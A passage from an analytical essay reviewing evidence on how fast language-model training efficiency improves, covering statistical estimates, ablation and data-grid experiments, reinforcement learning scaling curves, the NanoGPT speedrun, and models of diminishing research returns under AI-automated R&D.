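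Ho describes his own figure of 10, from February 2026, as a guess. He was fairly confident only that efficiency grows several-fold a year, because different approaches agree on that much. But the approaches are not very independent. Whitfill and colleagues took their compute figures from Epoch AI, whose researchers produced several of the other estimates, and both 2025 statistical models rely on Llama 3.1. A simpler comparison in the essay suggests a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU.

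Ho also doubts that better algorithms alone account for his figure. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so efficiency growth of 10 times a year would make it about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference.

### When better methods go with more compute

The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can bias the result in either direction. For example, if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the statistical model attributes their whole advantage to compute, so it overestimates the value of compute and underestimates software progress.

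Good methods could also go with less compute, because a developer with excellent methods may not need a huge training run to release the best product. The statistical model would then underestimate the value of compute and overestimate software progress. Whitfill simulated the problem for data set size, with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate fell to 16.5% when the correlation between data set size and quality of methods was 0.5, and rose to 93% when it was −0.5.

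Whitfill's tentative evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate exaggerates progress. Experiments with fixed methods put the scaling exponent for data at about 0.37, but the 2024 estimate used about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year. Ho, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

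The ninefold correction is probably much too large, though. The 2024 team's preferred equation leaves out the irreducible loss, so its exponent describes how total loss falls, even though most of that loss is irreducible. For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected formula in effect gives an exponent of only about 0.014 when applied to total loss, even with no selection bias. Leaving out the irreducible loss also shrinks the estimated yearly improvement in the same proportion as the exponent, so the two errors roughly cancel when one estimate is divided by the other. This fits the team's finding that putting the term back hardly changed its halving time. Whitfill acknowledged that the exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection bias.

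The general objection is still a good one, and it is why both 2025 papers estimated the value of compute within model families. Models in a family share a recipe, so their methods don't differ in quality, but few families have enough published data. Ho and colleagues also fitted a single line to all the models with known compute. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so compute looked more valuable than it did within families, and the estimated software gain fell from 6 to 2.7 times a year.

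### Uncounted compute and targeted tests

The estimates also depend on what counts as training compute. Leaving out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher is more defensible in estimates of catch-up than at the frontier, so Ho and colleagues excluded models that they knew to be distilled. With those models included, the yearly gain was about 5 times instead of 6, so distillation does not seem to explain their result. But developers often don't disclose distillation, or how much model-written text they use. Ho's essay suggests that even o3, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2025, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

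Developers also rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. Estimates of a model's compute often cover only pretraining, but its test scores also reflect post-training. This mattered little when post-training was a tiny part of the total. As developers use more compute for it, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from this uncounted compute.

The rise of reasoning models made this problem worse. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 analysis by Ho and Berg for Epoch AI, estimated that the early ones improved results as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would on tests such as MATH and GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. This one-time gain is similar in size to the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which the 2024 paper put at 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3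 to 46. But reasoning models also use more compute for every answer, which training compute doesn't include, so some of the tenfold gain comes from shifting compute from training to use.

No comparable estimate exists for the yearly growth of post-training efficiency. Anthropic has published an informal figure of 3x per year without giving its reasoning.

Developers can train specifically for well-known tests, which raises scores more than general ability and so also exaggerates efficiency growth. The data of Ho and colleagues show some specialization. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho thinks such training calls for only slightly more skepticism about fast progress, because models carry some of their improvement over to other tasks. He could not quantify the effect,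 and neither has anyone else in these studies.

### Byrnes's case against a steady exponential

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the usual figures are misleading. He says language models had two big algorithmic improvements, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably add up to less than a factor of 10, which is about 30% a year. Byrnes stresses that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

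He allows up to a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Five smaller changes together contribute a factor of less than 1.5, and he includes another factor of 2 for improvements that earlier work overlooked.

Byrnes attributes most of the 2024 trend to the method used to measure it. In a hypothetical case, developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then only train bigger ones, without improving any algorithms. If the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew tenfold with scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests it could, the 2024 method would still record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025.

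Byrnes separately considers what he calls optimizations, adjustments that make a particular training run work well on particular chips, such as dividing the work better among processors or storing numbers with fewer bits. They can make a careless first version perhaps 20 times as fast, but he argues that the gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number needs at least one bit. If a developer already uses 60% of its chips' capacity, perfect use would make training only about 1.7 times as fast.

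That ceiling limits the cost and speed of training, but not training efficiency counted in FLOPs, because a busier chip performs the same operations sooner. It therefore matters little for the estimates in the table. It matters more for a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year and included better use of hardware. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilization might fall from 60% to 40%, and its engineers might then bring it back to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold software gain, on top of the larger stock of chips, would count the same compute twice.

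Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000 and that of nanochat at $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes splits the drop as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
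| Optimizations | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The total fell by half about every nine months, much like the usual exponential, partly because of hardware. Removing hardware and optimizations leaves a factor of 40, or about 1.7 times a year, which is at the bottom of the published ranges. The split is a plausible guess, because Byrnes chose factors that multiply to 600 rather than retraining the model with one change at a time. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the check provides little evidence about gains that appear only at larger scale.

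Readers persuaded Byrnes to revise the first version of his essay. He raised his total for the smaller algorithmic improvements from 3–5 to 10, partly because a commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design had features that earlier measurements had left out. He also created a separate category for methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. Some readers defended Amodei by suggesting that fourfold was the current rate and that progress had been slower in earlier years. Byrnes replied that Amodei's words still implied at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he found unbelievable.

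In his essay, Ho accepts much of the same evidence but still estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year. This is partly because he includes post-training, whereas Byrnes counts reasoning and training on human feedback as changes that can't be measured as efficiency. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from scaling up old inventions. Better data could explain it, and Byrnes agrees that better data has made training more efficient, though he does not know by how much.

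Byrnes makes a good case that a steady trend does not imply a steady supply of new algorithms. He does not show that training efficiency has stopped growing, or that better data and new kinds of training must soon run out.

### Signs of a slowdown

None of these series shows a clear slowdown. The 2024 team tested for one by comparing progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. For every dividing year, the central estimate showed faster progress afterwards, though usually only slightly faster. The team had too little data to detect a modest change in either direction.

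The closest thing to a slowdown appears in the lines Ho and colleagues drew for fixed levels of ability. At the two highest levels, the compute requirement fell by only about half each year, compared with a median of about tenfold a year across all levels. But these two levels overlap and contain 8 and 6 models. Developers had also reached them only recently, so there had been little time for models that needed less compute to appear.

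Model ability has risen faster since 2024. The same team found that progress at the frontier sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. However, their test also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Using more data, Epoch AI later found that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% from October 2024.

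Epoch AI's newest trend for the ECI, which covers models up to August 2026, is a straight line. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini that month to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166, about on trend.

Growth looks much less regular over shorter periods. By the published scores, the frontier rose at about 9 points a year between December 2024 and October 2025, and at about 21 points a year over the next six months. The uncertainty range on a recent score spans about six points, so a few slow months would be very little evidence that progress had slowed.

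Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The last such model to set a record was GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and developers then put their effort into reasoning, so we can't tell from this rate whether the older approach was near its limit.

Even a perfectly measured ECI could not reveal a software ceiling, because developers can raise ECI scores with more compute as well as with better software. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and by their equation better software accounted for about 0.3 units of that. If software had stopped improving, growth in compute would still have raised ability by about 0.25 units a year. If developers had also increased training compute about 26-fold a year instead of 4 or 5 times, ability would have kept rising at the full 0.55 units a year, and the trend would have shown no sign that software had reached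 its ceiling.

The index could also flatten because growth in compute had slowed, even if software were far from any limit. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments drives the discovery of better methods. In their forecast, which uses OpenAI's spending projections and includes no software limit, slower growth in compute means that AI systems with a 50% success rate on month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

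A better test would track ability at a fixed amount of training compute, because that ability should level off near the effective limit. Ho and colleagues tried this with models whose compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a chosen amount. Ability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. These results show continued improvement, but each is based on only a few models. Developers have published too little about their recent training runs to extend the series.

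## Experiments that retrain old and new methods side by side

Comparisons of released models can rarely show which change made training more efficient. Experimenters can instead train old and new designs under the same conditions, changing one thing at a time. But few can afford to do this with models of commercial size, so the experiments use very small models, and most of their conclusions about large ones are extrapolations.

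### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT studied model-side gains using a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They have since revised the paper, so its figures differ from those in early summaries.

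| Modern part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. None of these changes doubled efficiency.

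The separate gains also didn't multiply when combined. The team trained an early-style Transformer with four of the old parts at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the Transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The predicted gain from multiplying was 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted trends gives gains of 2.7 and 5.9, so the shortfall depends somewhat on the method.

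A likely reason is that the parts of a modern design suit each other. An old part may do more damage in a modern model than it did in its original one. Testing parts one at a time would then exaggerate what each one contributed.

Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other research: up to 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, about 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3 times for better data. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total gain of up to about 76 times. The statistical estimate from 2024 implied a gain of 22,000 times, which is about 290 times as large.

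### How one invention looks like steady progress

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by the way the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted the rest with a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−s)

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and s is the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. The slope was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM's line is much flatter, so the gap between it and the Transformers widens as compute grows.

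Suppose, as Byrnes did, that developers adopt the Transformer and then only train bigger ones. They start in year 0 with the early-style version and 10^18 FLOPs, and increase compute 4.1-fold a year, the growth rate the team assumes for notable models. The fitted lines give these results:

| Year | Transformer's compute | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
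| 2 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 160 |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 400 |
| 6 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1,000 |

Training efficiency grows by 59% a year relative to the LSTM, or sixteenfold in six years, but it doesn't grow relative to the year-0 Transformer because nothing new has been invented. The team makes the same point with modern mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM and 0% relative to an ordinary Transformer.

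The other scale-dependent change is the move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's. The team used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain instead of running an experiment. The gain grows from about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOPs to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22, the budget the team uses for 2023.

That calculation uses the faulty 2022 constants, and the corrected ones would give about 2.4 instead of 3.7 for the rebalancing. The correction would hardly affect the total, because the team started from the early-style Transformer's extrapolated advantage over the LSTM, about 1,309 at the 2023 budget, and split it into factors of 352 for the new architecture and 3.7 for the rebalancing. A smaller rebalancing factor would make the architecture factor larger.

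Changes whose value doesn't depend on scale multiply the gain by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the team compares them by their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 1,309, which is 3.1 of the total 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88% of the gain. The total still differs from the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5, which could come from data, tokenizers, small inventions the team missed, or an error in the slopes.

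The slopes could easily be wrong. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs to train, so reaching the 2023 budget means extending the lines by a factor of about 65,000. Changing the difference between the slopes by up to 25% in either direction, with the loss at 10^16 FLOPs held fixed, would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper.

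The label "scale-invariant" is approximate. The slopes of the early and modern Transformers differ by only 0.004, but over a millionfold increase in compute, that difference would nearly double the efficiency gain from the modern components. The team has good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range it tested, but the figure of 3,360 is much less certain.

### Gains at two model sizes

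Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had drawn the same distinction earlier, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They called an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm until training runs are large. They tested several improvements on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps.

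| Improvement | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods simplify how a Transformer relates each token to the others, and they wasted compute at the smaller size. FlashAttention does the ordinary calculation in an order that suits the chip's memory. It saved almost no FLOPs but cut the time to train the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

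Sanderson and colleagues read the table as support for their two categories, but the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank when the model doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. With only two model sizes and unfinished training runs, the results don't show whether the combined gain would level off or disappear in larger models.

The results for the larger model are also hard to interpret. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1 by the team's definition, but the published figure is 0.96. The result for multi-query attention has the same problem.

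These gains nearly multiplied when combined. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.65 at the smaller size and 1.92 at the larger, while the measured combined gains were 3.48 and 1.80. A shortfall as large as MIT's is therefore not universal, and may depend on which parts an experimenter combines.

The team also estimated gains from published results. In these estimates, the compute-dependent inventions gave much larger gains, 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, compared with about 1.7 times each for layer normalization and rotary encoding. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by one of the team's members, puts the compute-dependent share of all past gains at perhaps 99%, which is a rough judgment. The 11-times figure for mixture-of-experts, for example, comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and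 Llama 3.1, which also differed in their data and chips.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that estimates a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOPs and another that estimates 20x at 10^20, with both gains growing with compute. If either estimate is right, scale-dependent inventions account for more than 88% of model-side progress.

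### Slopes and ceilings in reinforcement learning

The experiments so far concern pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on comparing recipes for this stage, mostly on mathematics with a model of 8 billion parameters. They described each recipe by a curve:

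R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of unseen problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The team's best recipe had a B of 2.01, which means a model makes 90% of its possible gain at 3.0 times M. Restoring an older loss function lowered B to 1.77, which raises the compute needed to 3.5 times M.

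Recipes differed in both slope and ceiling, and some that led on small budgets fell behind on large ones. For example, using small batches of problems or limiting how long the model could reason before answering gave faster early progress but a lower ceiling.

These ceilings are weak evidence of the effective limit of software, because developers can raise them. In one test, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team stored the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely. A larger mixture-of-experts model also beat the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A flattening curve shows that one recipe, with one model and one set of problems, is approaching its ceiling. The formula also assumes that a ceiling exists, which must be true of any score that can't exceed 100%.

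Khatri and colleagues also found that improvements interact, but in the opposite way from the MIT experiments. The precision fix greatly helped a basic recipe, but removing it from the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model made little difference because other changes already addressed much of the same problem. Here, removing parts individually would understate their value. Adding or removing improvements one at a time is therefore not a reliable way to measure what each is worth.

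### Crossing seven years of models with seven years of data

None of these experiments varied the pretraining data, but a grid experiment published in September 2026 varied both the data and the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters picked a published training recipe and a public text collection, then trained models using combinations of recipes and collections. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published their methods in detail. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered selection of web text.

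The experimenters used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs and looked for the best model size at each. They compared models by their scores on the same ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, rather than by loss, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. They then asked how much compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 version's score.

At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of better data improved training efficiency by a factor of 12.0 (about 1.51 times a year), and six years of better recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7 (about 1.24 times a year).

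The experimenters concluded that the gains from better recipes and better data are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs and found that adding a fixed amount for the recipe and a fixed amount for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the joint efficiency gain was 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over the six years from 2019 to 2025. Even the top of the published range, 1.65 times a year, gives only about 20 times, compared with about 44 times if the separate gains multiplied.

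The better recipe saves a factor of 3.7 without the 2025 data, but only about 1.25 once that data is in place. Similarly, the better data saves a factor of 12 without the 2025 recipe, but about 4 with it.

Both findings can be true, because one is about scores and the other is about compute. When each improvement adds a fixed number of points, the compute gains multiply only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Scores probably don't rise that way at this scale, where small models often do only slightly better than guessing. Scale could also contribute, because the best combination matches the 2019 pair at about 7 × 10^17 FLOPs, where modern recipes may give smaller gains than at 10^19. Real interactions between the improvements could explain part of the remaining 12% of the variation, though some of it is noise, since the experimenters trained each combination only once.

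The gains are independent in the weaker sense that better data usually helps whatever the recipe, so a developer can benefit from 2025 data without a 2025 recipe. But multiplying the two headline factors would overstate progress about threefold.

### Threefold or twelvefold from data

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data contributed a factor of at most 3, compared with 12 in the grid. They didn't test data themselves but took this number from a large 2024 comparison by Li and others, in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. But Li and others also claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. The grid's endpoint is newer still, so a factor of 12 isn't surprising.

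The grid's tests may also favor this kind of data. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, although it was released later and adds research papers, computer code and legal opinions. Little of that added material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might well reverse on a programming test, so the factor of 12 applies only to tests like these.

The two studies agree fairly well on the model side. In the grid, moving from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. The MIT team measured a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 between an early and a modern Transformer, depending on the method. Both results suggest that, at small scale, changes to the Transformer since its invention have improved efficiency only a few-fold. The grid starts in 2019, so it leaves out the largest model-side gain, the Transformer itself. Its result that data mattered about three times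 as much as models applies only to the years since 2019.

### What small models hide

The grid involves less extrapolation than the MIT study because the experimenters report gains only for the amounts of compute they used. Applying those gains to commercial models still requires extrapolation. Training Chinchilla took about 59,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the grid, and leading models since then have taken far more.

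Small experiments probably understate the value of model research in particular. Much of that research keeps large runs from failing, by preventing sudden jumps in the loss or by fitting the work into memory. Small runs seldom have these problems, so the fixes appear to have no benefit. On a large run, the old recipe might never reach the same loss with any amount of compute, in which case the compute-equivalent gain isn't a finite number. The MIT models also had a context length of only 128 tokens, which hides any improvement that helps with long documents.

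The gains from better data could shrink as models grow, because a small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large one may be able to absorb it and still learn the useful parts. Most collections in the grid are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Improvements from selection must eventually run out, since some selection from a fixed archive is the best one. The grid didn't test text written by experts or by other models, which isn't limited to what an archive already contains.

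Evidence from the largest models is scarce, but OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The acceleration is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had nearly reached a ceiling. Its cause is unclear, because a larger training budget, a better design and more code in the training data would each lower the loss on this sample.

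### The argument that most progress is data progress

One researcher who has trained language models had already suggested an experiment much like the grid, and predicted that data would matter more than algorithms. The researcher's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design and training setup. The researcher argues that the difference comes almost entirely from Qwen3's training data, which is larger and closer to the skills that people test. Forecasters who divide progress into compute and algorithms count any gains from data as algorithmic.

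On this view, developers have been doing something like coaching a student for an exam. They pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and build practice versions of common software for models to learn in. The researcher says that companies selling such data each earn around $1 billion a year. The researcher also admits to drawing on experience rather than detailed evidence.

The grid supports this view at small scale. The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is weaker evidence, because training on a larger data set also takes more compute, so part of the improvement comes from ordinary scaling. Some of the gain may also not carry over to other tasks, as with any training aimed at particular tests.

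*The sample efficiency black hole* points to a different kind of evidence, the short lag of about four months between the best closed models and openly released ones. A follower can copy a leader's data indirectly by collecting the answers the leader's models give, but can't copy its training settings and design details that way. The paper argues that catching up would be harder if those details drove most progress. This is suggestive, but followers can also read published papers and hire people who know the methods. Quick imitation shows that a leader's advantages are easy to copy, but doesn't quite show that they consist of data.

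### If compute stopped growing

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown could come from slower growth in compute rather than a limit in software. In the worked example, if developers stopped increasing compute in year 4, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stay at 400-fold, and measured progress would stop at once. Developers with little compute also gain much less from the same inventions. The MIT team estimates that a developer using 10^16 FLOPs would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms by 2023, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives for hardware over ten years.

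Forethought made a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOPs, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer, which was a one-time gain.

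A fixed budget could also make new inventions harder to find. A researcher who tried sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have abandoned it. Tom Davidson of Forethought has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. The reinforcement learning study supports Davidson's point about extrapolation, since the second half of its longest run could be predicted from the first half. But predicting the effect of doubling compute is much easier than predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase.

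Scale dependence could also leave more room for future progress. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new inventions worthwhile, so a developer who stopped at 10^32 FLOPs might have many more left to find than one who stopped at 10^27. Past progress at 10^18 FLOPs would then be a poor guide to what remains at either scale. The best possible software may therefore improve on current software by more at large compute budgets than at small ones, in which case no single multiple of today's efficiency describes the limit.

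How much to discount past growth rates depends on how people measured them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence makes rapid progress on fixed hardware less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months. If a company tests its current recipe against last quarter's, both use the Transformer, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect the result, and the measured gain comes mostly from new improvements. That reasoning seems right, but it applies only to the companies' private figures, which Davidson wants them to publish. The public estimates span many years and several changes of design, so they probably overstate what better software could achieve once compute stopped growing.

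## Whether each further gain takes more research effort

Training efficiency could take too much research effort to improve long before it reached the effective limit, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Economists summarize this rising difficulty with a number called r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work since the field began) doubles.

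Suppose r is 1.4 and a field employs the same number of people every year. Between year 10 and year 20, the total work done since the start doubles, so efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.4, or about 2.6. The next 2.6-fold gain takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40, so progress slows sharply even though the calculation assumes no limit on efficiency.

Efficiency can grow by a steady percentage each year only if research effort does too, and so far it has. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff at the leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Staff growth can't continue at this rate for long, since a company of 1,000 people that tripled its staff every year would employ 243,000 after five years.

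### What changes if AI does the research

If AI systems did the research, better software would add researchers by letting the same chips run more copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

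Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling then takes 1.5 months and the third 1.1. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, so in reality something else would have to stop the process. The dividing line is an r of 1:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | r | Months for the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
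| 2 times as much | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three rows. When r is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for the added difficulty. An r below 1 still allows a lot of progress at first. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. The threshold at 1 doesn't matter while people do the research, because better software doesn't create more people.

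### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. They can change the architecture, the optimizer and the code. The starting point in May 2024 was a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to train.

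By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used Claude to help sort the records by where each idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6 |

METR also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times as fast, and deep ones added a further factor of only 1.5. One of the shallower ideas, switching to a newly released library, made training 30% faster in record 12. But the deep ideas may matter more elsewhere. The Muon optimizer, which a contestant invented for the third record, was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

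Progress was much faster at the start. Contestants cut the time to about three minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold gain in eight months, or a doubling of speed every two months. The record then hardly moved until July, and some observers thought progress had ended. Over the next three months, contestants cut the time by another 20%. Speed roughly doubled between January 2025 and March 2026, so a doubling took about 14 months instead of two.

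One researcher charted progress against lines of code and found that the improvements had become smaller and took more code. A critic suggested that the downward bend in the curve was evidence against a constant r. The researcher replied that a constant r gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, and the charts' axes were not both logarithmic. Two more improvements had appeared that week, so the contest had not reached a limit. Lines of code are also a poor measure of effort, since one contestant spent five hours changing a single line.

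### What a 1% speedup costs

In July 2026, METR estimated how much work went into the records. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved speed by 9.8%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record, then raised Claude's estimates by 58% because they were too low for those six. Since January 2025, a 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, up from about $200 before then.

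Early contestants mostly copied published inventions that others had already done the research for, so that twelvefold rise doesn't simply mean that ideas were running out. METR estimates that a borrowed idea takes about two hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, and an original one about eight times as long.

After January 2025, the research effort needed for a 1% gain stayed flat while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The two contestants plausibly explained that good ideas became scarcer but their tools and intuition improved. METR doubts that the effort would stay flat over a wider range.

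This is hard to turn into a value of r. If each 1% gain always cost the same, each doubling would take no more work than the last, and r would grow without limit. But estimated total spending rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, a factor of 5, while speed rose by a factor of 2.3, which makes r about 0.5. These totals leave out the research that contestants borrowed. If that research had cost $1 million, adding it to both totals would raise r to nearly 5. The speedrun is therefore good evidence of how costs changed within the contest, but it doesn't establish whether r is above 1.

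The estimates of effort are also rough. One contestant reported 40 hours of work on a record that Claude estimated at about seven. METR's total of 1,650 hours for the whole contest leaves out roughly 500 hours of general thinking and discussion reported in the same two interviews. The list of records also omits the work of anyone who tried but never set one. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that ten people account for 90% of the speedup, but that doesn't show how many others tried.

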